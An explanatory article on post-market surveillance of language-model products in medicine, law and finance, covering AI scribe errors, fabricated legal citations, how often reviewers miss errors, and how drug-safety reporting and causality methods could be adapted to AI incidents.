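# Post-market surveillance of language models in medicine, law and finance

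## What surveillance after release is, and why language models need it

Post-market surveillance means collecting and analysing safety information about a product after its release, and acting on it. The practice is best known from medicine. As Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recount in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), the US Congress has since 1962 required drug companies to report adverse reactions, because some harms show up only once many people use a product. Doctors, lawyers and financial firms now work with products built on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to generate new text in response to a request. These products also make errors that nobody saw before release.

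One such error came from an AI scribe, software that turns a recording of a consultation into a draft clinical note. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe on video recordings of simulated medication histories and compared its notes with a human's. One patient was allergic to prawns, but the scribe's note gave the allergies as "nil known", so a later reader would have had no reason to ask about the allergy.

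In law, the typical error is a fabricated citation, a reference to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist. For example, a lawyer may ask a research tool for a precedent, receive an invented case with a plausible name, court and year, and file a brief that relies on it. Gailmard and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which legal research tools invented material at high rates, although vendors had advertised them as free of the problem. The tools have changed since then, which is part of what makes their error rates hard to track.

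In finance, suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer she can withdraw money early from a fixed-term account at no charge. The contract imposes a penalty, and she finds out months later. The chatbot's answer, like the note and the brief, would have read well. To see the mistake in each case, a reader needs something from outside the text: what the patient said, a law library or the contract.

Physicians and lawyers now routinely use AI. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of US physicians used at least one AI application in their practice, most often to summarise research. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) bases the figure in its title on a survey of more than 700 lawyers about AI at work. Both surveys cover AI in general, not language models specifically, and people who use AI may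 be more likely to respond.

### Why tests before release miss errors

Language models need surveillance after release partly because tests before release are usually too small to find rare errors. If an error occurs with probability $p$ at each use, independently of the other uses, a test of $n$ uses will find it at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. Suppose an AI scribe omits an allergy from one in 10,000 notes. A vendor that checks 1,000 notes has slightly less than a 10% chance of seeing the error. For a 95% chance, it would have to check about 30,000 notes, comparing each with what the patient said. Hospitals that then use the product for a million consultations can expect about a hundred notes with a missing allergy. The problem remains as models improve, because rarer errors take larger tests to find, and more people usually come to rely on the product.

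The calculation also makes the test look more reliable than it is, because it assumes that the test notes resemble the real ones. Unlike a glucose meter, which only has to handle a drop of blood, a scribe has to handle whatever people in a room say, in any order and any accent, with interruptions, and no test set covers that whole range.

The same recording can also yield a correct note once and a wrong note the next time, because many products pick each word partly at random from among the likely ones. One correct note is therefore weak evidence that the product will handle even that recording correctly again. An expert named Satterfield told Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, that AI scribes are much harder to audit than traditional software because they don't fail in predictable ways.

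The developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which many different products are built, cannot foresee all its uses. Gailmard and colleagues point out that companies that adapt such a model to a task can unintentionally introduce new faults or weaken its safety features. Professionals also bypass specialised products. Of more than 1,500 people in law, tax, risk and government surveyed for the Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), more than half used public tools such as ChatGPT for work. The chatbot was not sold to them as a legal research product, so quite possibly nobody tested it for that use. Because developers change models after sale, a test result may also describe a version that is no longer in use.

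Most tests of AI scribes score the first draft of a note. But Klang (2026) argues that the harm may come later, once a doctor has signed the note and other people and programs copy it, summarise it, code it for billing or feed it to another AI tool. A wrong allergy field can spread through a patient's record before anyone relies on it to prescribe a drug, and a test of the draft doesn't cover those later steps.

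Testing is still useful, and errors found in use can become test cases for the next version. But some errors will reach users however thorough the tests are. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) reached the same view of AI policy in general in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested. They concluded that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, so governments need a way to learn of the harms that occur in practice.

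### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary of post-market surveillance comes from drug safety, and one case can illustrate much of it. In slides that the US National Academies have put online, a physician describes a patient with serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The decision was to stop the drug, but the scribe's note read "Continue tacrolimus."

Suppose a colleague follows the note, the patient keeps taking the drug and her kidneys are damaged. This is an adverse event, meaning a harm that occurred while a product was in use, whether or not anyone knows that the product caused it. The definition leaves the cause open because the person who files a report can seldom determine it (tacrolimus can damage kidneys even when the scribe makes no error), and waiting for proof would delay the discovery of problems.

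If the physician spots the line before signing, the same mistake is a near miss, an error that could have caused harm but did not, either because somebody caught it or by chance. Near misses are worth collecting because they reveal the same fault without harm to a patient.

One reversed instruction is an anecdote, but twenty from several hospitals that use the same scribe would be a signal. A signal is a pattern in reports or other data that suggests a new or larger risk and calls for investigation. It does not prove that the risk exists, because the hospitals that sent the reports might have been more alert than the rest.

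Such data can come from passive or active surveillance. Passive surveillance relies on reports sent in by people or firms, and Gailmard and colleagues include adverse event reporting in this category. Active surveillance involves testing the product or sampling its use to find errors, as when a hospital checks fifty random notes a month against the recordings. Passive surveillance is cheap and can reveal faults that no one thought to look for, but only if somebody notices them. Active surveillance can yield an error rate, though mainly for the kinds of error the checkers had in mind.

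Calculating an error rate requires knowing how many times the software was used as well as how many errors it made. The OECD's *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, describes reports from clinicians at the health provider Kaiser Permanente in Oakland, California, that Abridge's note-taking software often produced inaccurate notes. "Often" might mean one note in three or one in three hundred, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to withdraw the software.

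The researchers did have a denominator for the simulated medication histories, which contained 46 errors in 2,160 items of information, or about 2%. But the right denominator depends on the question. To find how often the scribe leaves out an allergy, one would divide by the number of patients who had an allergy to record, which is surely far below 2,160. Gailmard and colleagues put missing base rates first among the unsolved problems of AI incident reporting. Without figures on how widely a model is used, or how often people give it a certain kind of task, one can learn little about the size of a risk from incident reports.

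### Who can see what

The developer is the company that trains the underlying language model. The vendor, which may be the same company, builds a professional product on the model and sells it. The deployer is the hospital, law firm, court or financial firm that uses the product. The professional is the doctor, lawyer or adviser who works there on behalf of a patient or client.

Developers know the most about how a model behaves and fails, but they see at most the text that passes through their servers when it is used, and contracts or privacy rules may keep even that from them. They cannot see whether a patient later had an allergic reaction. A vendor has its product's logs, its customers' complaints and perhaps users' corrections to drafts. It also knows how many notes or answers the product has generated, so it usually has the denominator for calculating an error rate. If it rents the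 model from another company, it cannot inspect the model itself.

Deployers, by contrast, can see what happened after the model was used but know little about the product. A hospital holds both the faulty note and the record of the emergency admission that followed, and could connect the two. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports a trial at one medical group in which clinicians audited random samples of their own notes. It explains that the models are proprietary and differ between products, so the researchers could judge them only by their output.

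Financial firms have the same problem. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, published a survey of AI in finance. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material to their business. Only about half of the firms that completed the full survey reported ongoing monitoring. A Chinese news report on the survey, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), adds that just 24% said they had a deep understanding of these outside systems, while 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. About a hundred firms supplied these figures about themselves, so the true picture could be somewhat worse.

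A professional who was in the room or has read the file has the best chance of catching an error on the spot, but sees only the finished text. Healthcare Dive's experts warn that when a patient says something unclear, an AI scribe resolves the ambiguity without alerting the clinician to it. With a customer chatbot, the customer may be the first person to read a message. DIGIT reports that 16% of firms in the full survey use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, for automated customer communications.

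Patients and clients are often the only people who know the correct information, and they feel the harm first, but they may never see the note or learn that software drafted it. In the allergy case, the patient knows about the prawns, the hospital has the note, the vendor can count the notes, and the developer is best able to explain the fault. Unless someone makes them share what they know, each can reasonably treat the error as a one-off.

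### Six choices that define a reporting system

Pooling requires rules, and many doctors would welcome them. Physicians in the American Medical Association survey ranked post-market surveillance second among seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI, behind clear rules on liability. Gailmard and colleagues divide the design of a reporting system into six choices.

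The designers must first decide which events are reportable, and whether reporting each one is required or optional. If only injuries count, no one records a missing allergy that a nurse catches before it causes harm. But counting every mistake can make serious ones hard to find among trivial ones, such as the wrong dates of birth that made up nine of the 46 errors in the simulated medication histories. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, sorts adverse events by how serious they are, whether they were unexpected and whether the product caused them.

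Whoever runs the surveillance must also specify what a report contains and how to send it. This is harder for language models than for pills, because an investigator will want the product version and the input and output text, and in medicine and law much of that text is confidential.

The law can require some parties to report problems and invite others to do so voluntarily. Under the FDA's device rules, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report, while individual clinicians and patients may. Gailmard and colleagues favour a similar mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting for AI. How soon reports are due is a separate decision. EU data protection law gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. A short deadline gives earlier warning, but the reports contain less detail.

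Sharing covers who receives the reports and what they do with them. Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 US reporting systems and found that all of them give the public some access to the data, though sometimes only as anonymised reports or totals. The remaining choice concerns penalties for failing to report and protections for those who do. American pilots who report a safety problem to a confidential system run by NASA gain some immunity from penalties such as suspension of their flying certificate. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, offers its contributors no formal protection.

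Courts and financial supervisors never set out to build a surveillance system for software, but the same six choices describe what they do:

| | Drugs (US) | Devices (US) | Courts (US) | Finance (UK) | AI incident databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable events | Adverse events, above all serious and unexpected ones | Deaths, serious injuries, some malfunctions | No fixed list; in practice, fabricated citations in filings | Complaints, serious breaches, major operational incidents | Harms and near misses involving AI, as each database defines them |
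| Information and process | Standard case report to the FDA | Standard device report to the FDA | Motion, court order or lawyer's correction | Notifications and complaints data to the FCA | Web form or news coverage |
| Reporters | Companies must; clinicians and patients may | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must; others may | Opposing lawyers, judges, the filing lawyer | Firms must; customers may complain | Anyone |
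| Timing | 15 days if serious and unexpected; otherwise periodic | Usually 30 days for manufacturers, 10 working days for hospitals | No general deadline | At once for serious matters; periodic for complaints data | None |
| Sharing | Public database | Public database | Public rulings and case files | Mostly confidential; some complaints data public | Public |
| Penalties and protections | FDA enforcement; some liability protection for voluntary reporters | FDA enforcement; a report is no admission of fault | Fines, costs, professional discipline | Fines and redress | No penalties; no formal protections |

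## Noticing an error and tracing it to the model

Before anyone can report an error by a language model, somebody has to notice it and realise that a model made it. For many errors, this never happens. For example, a doctor may sign a note drafted by a model without seeing a mistake in it. Afterwards, nobody may come across the mistake, or a nurse may find it months later and assume that the doctor mistyped.

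Suppose doctors at a group of hospitals use an AI scribe to draft 100,000 notes in a year, and 1,000 of the drafts contain a serious error.

| Step | Errors left | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|
| The scribe makes a serious error | 1,000 | 1% of notes |
| The doctor signs the note without correcting it | 750 | 75% |
| Someone later discovers the error | 150 | 20% |
| Someone traces it to the scribe | 50 | 33% |
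| Someone reports it | 5 | 10% |

The shares multiply, so only one error in 200 is reported. A safety officer who divided the five reports by the number of notes would conclude that the scribe makes one serious error per 20,000 notes, when the actual rate is one per 100.

More generally, the expected number of reports is

$$R = N \cdot e \cdot m \cdot d \cdot t \cdot r$$

where $N$ is the number of notes, $e$ is the rate of serious errors, and $m$, $d$, $t$ and $r$ are the shares that reviewers miss, that someone discovers, that someone traces and that someone reports. The hospitals know $R$, and the vendor can tell them $N$. To work out $e$, they would need the other four as well.

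Trends in the number of reports are just as hard to interpret. Suppose that the next year the vendor halves the number of serious errors, while a training course makes staff twice as likely to report the errors they trace. The hospitals would again receive five reports and could not tell from the count that the scribe had improved.

Researchers have measured how often the tools err and, less thoroughly, how much reviewers miss. The later shares are still largely guesswork.

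### How often the tools make errors

For *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted, through three commercial scribes in the summer of 2026. AI models searched the resulting 565 notes for possible errors, and a panel of models then checked each important one against the transcript and tried to refute it. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Many of the surviving errors concerned allergies or medication, and two of the scribes recorded physical examinations that could not have happened because the consultations were by telephone. An outside clinician checked 12 of the surviving errors and upheld all of them. The scribes had no access to patient records, which in a clinic would often supply names and dates. Excluding errors in names and dates, 24.8% of the notes had at least one surviving error.

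These percentages depend heavily on what the reviewer counts as an error. When the researchers gave the same model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, it confirmed 79.0% of suspected errors, up from 9.3%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in their sample contained a failure. A buyer learns very little from comparing two vendors' error rates without knowing how each vendor counted errors.

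Errors that could seriously hurt a patient are less common. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at UC Davis Health in California, where 31 physicians used an AI scribe in the summer of 2024 and rated 356 of their own drafts. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and errors that could cause serious harm if uncorrected in 5.3%. One draft, for instance, contained an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the physician's plan. The 1% in the hypothetical example is therefore low, at least for that product at that time. The physicians could count only the errors they noticed, so the true rates may be higher.

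In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played 14 recorded encounters with simulated patients to five scribes and found an average of 3.0 errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm. About three-quarters of all errors were omissions. Two scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy, although one of them was a free product that performed much worse than the rest.

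Ontario's procurement agency tested AI scribes on two simulated consultations before putting 20 vendors on its approved list. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that 12 of the 20 products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and nine fabricated information. Accuracy made up only 4% of a vendor's possible score and had no minimum, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still be approved. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian research organisation, notes that the findings apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025. The figures cannot show whether scribes have improved since, because each group of researchers counted errors differently.

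People make errors in notes too, and some of the errors in these studies would have occurred without AI. But in a Veterans Health Administration study that Federal Practitioner, a medical news outlet, covered in 2026, human clinicians wrote better notes than 11 AI scribes on the same five simulated cases. The gap was widest in cases with background noise or a speaker wearing a mask.

The best-known measurement for legal research tools is now dated. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested commercial products that retrieve legal documents and generate an answer from them. They found hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported content, at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

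Newer studies suggest that general-purpose models still produce false citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research in which the rate of false citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), roughly a third of the references to laws and precedents in essays by OpenAI's o3 model were false. The error rate was 66.9% for precedents and 14.8% for statutes. OpenAI has since replaced these models, and neither result comes from a specialised legal product, but both are relevant to the many professionals who use public chatbots for work.

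### What gets past the reviewer

Hospitals and law firms rely on professionals to catch these errors before they cause harm. Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors research centre at the US hospital group MedStar Health, doubts that this works. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) quotes him as saying that 75% of physicians in simulations missed an error in an AI-drafted message to a patient.

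Ratwani did not name the study, but his description fits an experiment that researchers from MedStar, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory published in 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained significant errors. One draft gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and another had a typo in a drug's name. A third failed to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The last offered generic advice about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

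Only five of the 20 physicians caught the ketoacidosis error. The other 15 are Ratwani's 75%. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 physicians missed each error, so 75% is the highest miss rate. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and that one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent any given faulty draft unedited. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

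Twenty physicians in one region are too few to establish a general rate, and they might have taken more care with real patients than with the fictitious ones in the experiment. But the researchers suspected that the physicians' attention slipped because most of the drafts were fine. If so, it could slip further in a clinic where significant errors are rarer than in the experiment, where more than a fifth of the drafts contained one.

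Unlike the physicians in the simulation, a doctor who signs a note took part in the conversation, but nobody knows how much this helps. Anderson told Federal Practitioner in 2026 that no research had examined the edited notes that enter patients' charts. At UC Davis, physicians left 14.9% of 960 drafts unedited, though those drafts may have been correct. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians. Review also catches real mistakes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, an analysis of 200 encounters, found that clinicians mostly edited clinical facts such as orders, symptoms and prescriptions, and less often the wording.

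Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch in a clinical note. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial scribes and found that omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. They explain that a reviewer can recognise a wrong statement when she reads it, but has to recall a missing one. After seeing several more patients, a doctor may no longer remember that the first one mentioned an allergy.

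Physicians in the message simulation caught omissions about as often as factual errors, which seems to contradict this. But they had the patient's message beside the draft, while a doctor who reviews a note at the end of the day usually has only the note.

Hospitals could have a second AI model compare each note with the transcript, but current models have the same weakness more severely. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) prepared pairs of notes that differed by a single error and tested whether AI reviewers gave the faulty note a lower score. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the reviewers scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when a fact was missing. They did better when prompted to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note, but the more sensitive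 of the two methods that did this still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

Some professionals also skip the review. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which someone who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Under official guidelines in Ontario, doctors were supposed to check their AI scribes' notes, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had.

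### Which errors come to light later

Once a reviewer has missed an error, the chance that anyone will find it depends on who else can check the text and whether they have a reason to. A fabricated citation in a legal brief is among the errors most likely to be found. The opposing lawyer receives the brief, wants to find fault with it and can look up the case in minutes, as can the judge's staff. If the case does not exist, they can establish the error without expert judgement.

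Other legal errors are harder to notice. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) complained that the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis often cite real cases that do not support the point at issue. An opponent has to read and understand the case to discover this. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that invented cases are only the simplest kind of failure, and that a proper test would also check for authority the model left out. An opponent who doesn't know of the omitted precedent won't notice that it is missing.

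Public counts of court cases over-represent the errors that are easiest to check. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that one tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by autumn 2026. UNC Law Library points out that such lists contain only cases where someone got caught and the court reported it.

No opposing party checks a clinical note for errors, and the next doctor who reads it has little reason to suspect it. Patients can sometimes find errors in their own records. KevinMD's *The hidden risks of AI documentation tools in clinical practice* (2026) describes a patient who raised a false entry with her physician, who had not meant to add it and had not caught it before finalising the chart. Omissions are harder to find, because a patient would have to read the whole record and notice that, for example, it doesn't mention her allergy.

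Even a harmful omission can go unnoticed. If a patient tells her doctor she has lost weight and the AI scribe leaves it out of the note, another doctor may order a scan six months later than he otherwise would have. The late diagnosis will look like the many that happen without any error, and nobody will think to check the old note against a conversation that the patient and her doctor only partly remember.

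Bad financial advice can be even harder to recognise. Suppose a model's summary of a client's circumstances omits her plan to retire in two years, and her adviser relies on it and recommends a fund that is too risky for her. She has no reason to complain if the market rises, and she may blame the market if it falls. The bank customer wrongly told that she could withdraw her savings free of charge will at least see the penalty on her statement, but this client would have to work out what a better adviser would have recommended to notice the mistake.

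### Recognising that a model was involved

A fabricated citation also suggests that a model produced it. Lawyers misquote cases and get page numbers wrong, but they rarely invent an entire decision with parties, a court and a date, so a judge who finds one will now immediately suspect AI. An allergy missing from a patient's notes doesn't raise the same suspicion, because doctors forgot to record allergies long before they had AI scribes.

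Nicoleta Economou, who directs Duke Health's programme for evaluating and governing AI, said at an event covered by Healthcare Innovation that health systems have no standard way to detect when AI contributed to a safety event. Patients and staff may not know that AI was in use. Even when they do, they may not know which version made the error. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version identifier for any of the three AI scribes they audited, so they could record only the dates on which the scribes wrote the notes.

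Pennsylvania requires hospitals and certain other facilities to report patient safety events, including those that cause no harm. The Patient Safety Authority (2025), the state agency that analyses these reports, searched a limited sample for events involving AI. In most of those it found, AI had helped to prevent or detect a problem, for instance by picking up a finding on a scan that a person had missed. Very few reports described AI as a cause or contributing factor. The agency's examples were misread images and a monitoring program that produced so many notifications that staff were reportedly late to identify an urgent finding, neither of which resembles an error in an AI scribe's note.

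The agency warned that the true number could be higher. A search finds only reports that mention AI or the name of the product, and staff may not know that the software they used contained AI. They may also fail to see how its design contributed to an event, and so leave out details an analyst would need. When a clinician follows a poor recommendation, nobody may realise for a long time that it was poor.

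Staff may also disagree about what counts as an event. In the Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*, Jones, the agency's director of data science and research, suggests that many clinicians may see rejecting an AI tool's unsuitable recommendation as a normal part of working with AI and so not report it. Doctors probably wouldn't report the 250 errors they correct in the invented example either. These near misses would be easy to document, since the doctor has both the faulty draft and the right answer, but correcting drafts is part of her job.

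Pennsylvania received 326,672 reports of all kinds in 2025, according to *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* (Kepner and Jones, 2026). This total can't be used to calculate a meaningful rate of AI events, because the agency searched only a sample of reports and did not publish a count. However, about 96% of the reports concerned incidents that did not seriously injure anyone, so staff in Pennsylvania clearly report minor problems in large numbers. A general reluctance to file reports is therefore unlikely to be the main reason so few reports identify AI as a cause.

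AI may have caused few safety events in these facilities. Most errors in notes do no harm, and the search took place in 2025, when fewer hospitals may have been using scribes. But the database is also a poor place to look for scribe errors, because it covers hospitals, outpatient surgery centres, birthing centres and abortion facilities, whereas scribes have spread fastest in outpatient care, including ordinary doctors' offices. Given how often scribes make errors in tests, the low number is better evidence of what staff can recognise than of how safe the products are.

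### AI flags in hospital reporting systems

The Patient Safety Authority has asked staff to write "AI" and the name of the product in their reports. Some hospitals are building this into the reporting form. At MedStar, staff can flag in the existing reporting system that a possible safety problem involves AI. Duke, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding a similar flag and has opened a separate inbox for AI problems that do not affect safety. Clinicians who know about AI help review some of the reports and work with the people responsible for the product to find the cause.

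A flag makes reports easier to find and count, and Duke's reviewers may recognise a pattern that the person who filed the report could not. But Ratwani, whose own hospital group uses one, calls it "a weak solution" that will not catch much. Frontline staff may attribute a problem to something other than AI and so have no reason to tick the box. He still thinks hospitals need some immediate way to report problems while they develop better methods.

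The invented example supports his point. Suppose a flag and some training double the number of errors that staff trace to the scribe, from 50 to 100. If staff still report one in ten, the hospitals will receive ten reports instead of five. This would be a real gain, because ten similar reports are more likely to prompt an investigation. But the flag would do nothing about the 600 errors that doctors missed and nobody later discovered.

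Tracing errors would take less guesswork if hospitals automatically stored the AI scribe's original draft and software version with the signed note. A nurse who found an allergy missing from the note would then not need to know that the doctor had used a scribe. Hospitals would still have to look for errors that nobody has noticed, so MedStar is working towards regular tests of its AI tools.

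## How drug safety monitoring collects and judges reports

Someone who traces an error to a product needs somewhere to report it, and investigators need a way to judge whether the product was responsible. Drug regulators have worked on both problems since the early 1960s, in a field now called pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects.

Drug safety monitoring grew out of the thalidomide disaster. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. In 1961 two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia, independently linked it to severely shortened limbs in newborns. The company withdrew the drug that November, but thalidomide harmed an estimated 10,000 children or more. The malformation was normally so rare that a handful of cases could alarm a specialist, but doctors had no agreed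 place to report their suspicions.

In the 1960s, governments began setting up systems to collect reports of suspected harm from drugs. The United States tightened its drug law in 1962, Britain began collecting doctors' reports on yellow cards in 1964, and in 1968 ten countries started pooling reports through the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO's database, VigiBase, now holds tens of millions of reports from more than 150 countries.

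### From the clinic to the world database

Suppose a 58-year-old woman starts a new tablet for high blood pressure. Three weeks later her skin turns yellow, and she spends two nights in hospital with an inflamed liver. Her doctor suspects the tablet and tells the manufacturer.

The manufacturer first checks that the report has four elements: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and an adverse event. The patient's age or initials are enough, because they only need to show that she exists and help the manufacturer recognise a second report about her. The requirements are minimal because reporters need only suspect that the drug caused the event. A good report also includes the dose, dates, batch number, other medicines, test results and an account of what happened.

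Next, a coder translates the doctor's words into terms from MedDRA, an international medical dictionary for regulators. "Went yellow" becomes "Jaundice", which belongs to a broader group of liver disorders, so an analyst can find similar cases however their reporters described them. The dictionary is so detailed that two coders can easily file similar events under different terms, which is one reason for the broader groups. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) used a dataset of 55,177 US cases with 9,168 different event terms.

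The manufacturer then works out how quickly it must report. A reaction is serious if it kills the patient or threatens her life, puts her in hospital or keeps her there longer, leaves a lasting disability, causes a birth defect, or needs treatment to prevent such an outcome. The woman's jaundice counts as serious because she went into hospital, while a severe headache that passes in an hour would not. If the drug's official label doesn't mention liver problems, the jaundice is also unexpected, and US rules give the manufacturer 15 calendar days to send the FDA an expedited report. A reaction that was not serious, or was already on the label, could wait for the next periodic report.

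Since 1 October 2026, the FDA has required manufacturers that send these reports from their own databases to use E2B(R3), the latest version of an international electronic format. Smaller companies can type their reports into a web form instead. National authorities pass reports on to VigiBase, where an analyst can compare the woman's case with others from Brazil or Japan.

### Judging a single case

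None of these steps establishes that the tablet inflamed the woman's liver. To judge that, assessors often use the Naranjo scale, a set of ten questions that researchers in Toronto published in 1981. An unknown answer scores zero. Suppose that tests ruled out viral hepatitis and that she recovered after stopping the tablet:

| Question | Yes | No | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have conclusive reports described this reaction before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
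| Did the event begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did she improve after stopping it or taking an antidote? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did the event return when she took it again? | +2 | −1 | 0 (not tried) |
| Could something else have caused the event? | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Did it return when she took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 (not tried) |
| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug? | +1 | 0 | 0 (not tested) |
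| Was it worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 (unknown) |
| Had she reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Total** | | | **6** |

A total of 9 or more classes the drug as a definite cause, 5 to 8 as a probable one, 1 to 4 as a possible one, and 0 or less as a doubtful one. Her 6 rates as probable. The score depends partly on how thoroughly the doctor investigated. If nobody had tested her for hepatitis, the answer about other causes would be unknown, and her total would fall to 4, which rates as possible.

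Assessors call stopping the drug a dechallenge and giving it again a rechallenge. Recovery after a dechallenge suggests that the drug caused the illness but doesn't prove it, because many illnesses clear up on their own. If the jaundice returned when the patient took the tablet again, coincidence would be much less likely. But few doctors would deliberately risk inflaming a patient's liver again, so many rechallenges are accidents, as when another doctor prescribes the same drug. Even a positive rechallenge would only raise this patient's score to 8, which is still "probable", because the scale gives a point for earlier reports and a newly discovered reaction has none.

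In the WHO's method, an assessor weighs the timing, the other possible causes and what happened after the patient stopped the drug, then classes the link as certain, probable, possible or unlikely. Two more categories cover cases that need more data and cases that nobody can assess. The woman's case would most likely be "probable" here too. Because this method relies more on clinical judgement than a points system does, it suits unusual cases but gives assessors more room to disagree.

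### The same form for a wrong dose

Now suppose a doctor asks an AI assistant how to prescribe methotrexate to a man with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients with this disease take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. The assistant searches the clinic's guidelines and recommends 15 mg a day. The doctor prescribes that, and ten days later the man is in hospital with mouth ulcers and dangerously low blood counts. A pharmacist spots the mistake and fills in a report based on the drug form:

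| Field | Liver case | Methotrexate case |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Woman, 58 | Man, 66 |
| Reporter | Her doctor | Hospital pharmacist |
| Suspected product | Blood pressure tablet | AI assistant, its vendor and the underlying model; methotrexate |
| Event | Jaundice | Daily dose recommended instead of weekly; low blood counts |
| Seriousness | Hospital admission | Hospital admission |
| Dates | First and last tablet, onset | Time of the answer, prescription, first and last dose, onset |
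| Batch | Number on the packet | Model version, settings, full prompt, retrieved documents |
| Other possible causes | Hepatitis, other medicines | Doctor's slip, faulty guideline, prescribing software |
| Product used again | Not tried | Same prompt rerun 50 times, 6 answers wrong |

A report form for language models can use the same patient and reporter details and the same seriousness test as a drug safety form, but it needs a broader definition of an event. A wrong answer should count as an event even if a pharmacist stops the prescription in time, because otherwise near misses will not be recorded.

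The batch number is the hardest detail to replace. On a packet of tablets, it lets the manufacturer test other tablets made at the same time and find out who received them. A model's version number partly serves this purpose, but two hospitals with the same version can get different answers because the vendor chose different settings or the assistant retrieved different documents. If the clinic's guideline said "daily" because of a typo, the assistant may have copied the error, and a new model might do the same. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) recommends tracking versions and the origin of information, particularly for foundation models that developers update or that draw on outside sources.

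Lopez and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models judged whether drugs had caused adverse events. Adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words, reportedly raised the models' agreement with experts from 45% to 72%. A report that named the model but omitted the temperature could lead an investigator to look for the fault in the wrong place.

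The pharmacist cannot know the temperature, so the software would have to fill in such fields. Automatic logging is feasible at least for medical images. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes hospital software that logs the input, output, time, model version and clinician's response whenever a model analyses an image. The clinician can add a correction or record what happened next. Because the images identify patients, the platform processes them inside the hospital under a formal privacy framework. Prompts about patients would need similar protection, and removing identifying details before sharing a prompt could also remove the phrase that caused the model's error.

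### Rerunning the prompt

Rerunning the prompt resembles a rechallenge but puts no patient at risk. An investigator can also repeat it as often as she likes, changing one thing at a time. If the wrong dose disappears when she removes a particular guideline, that guideline is probably the cause.

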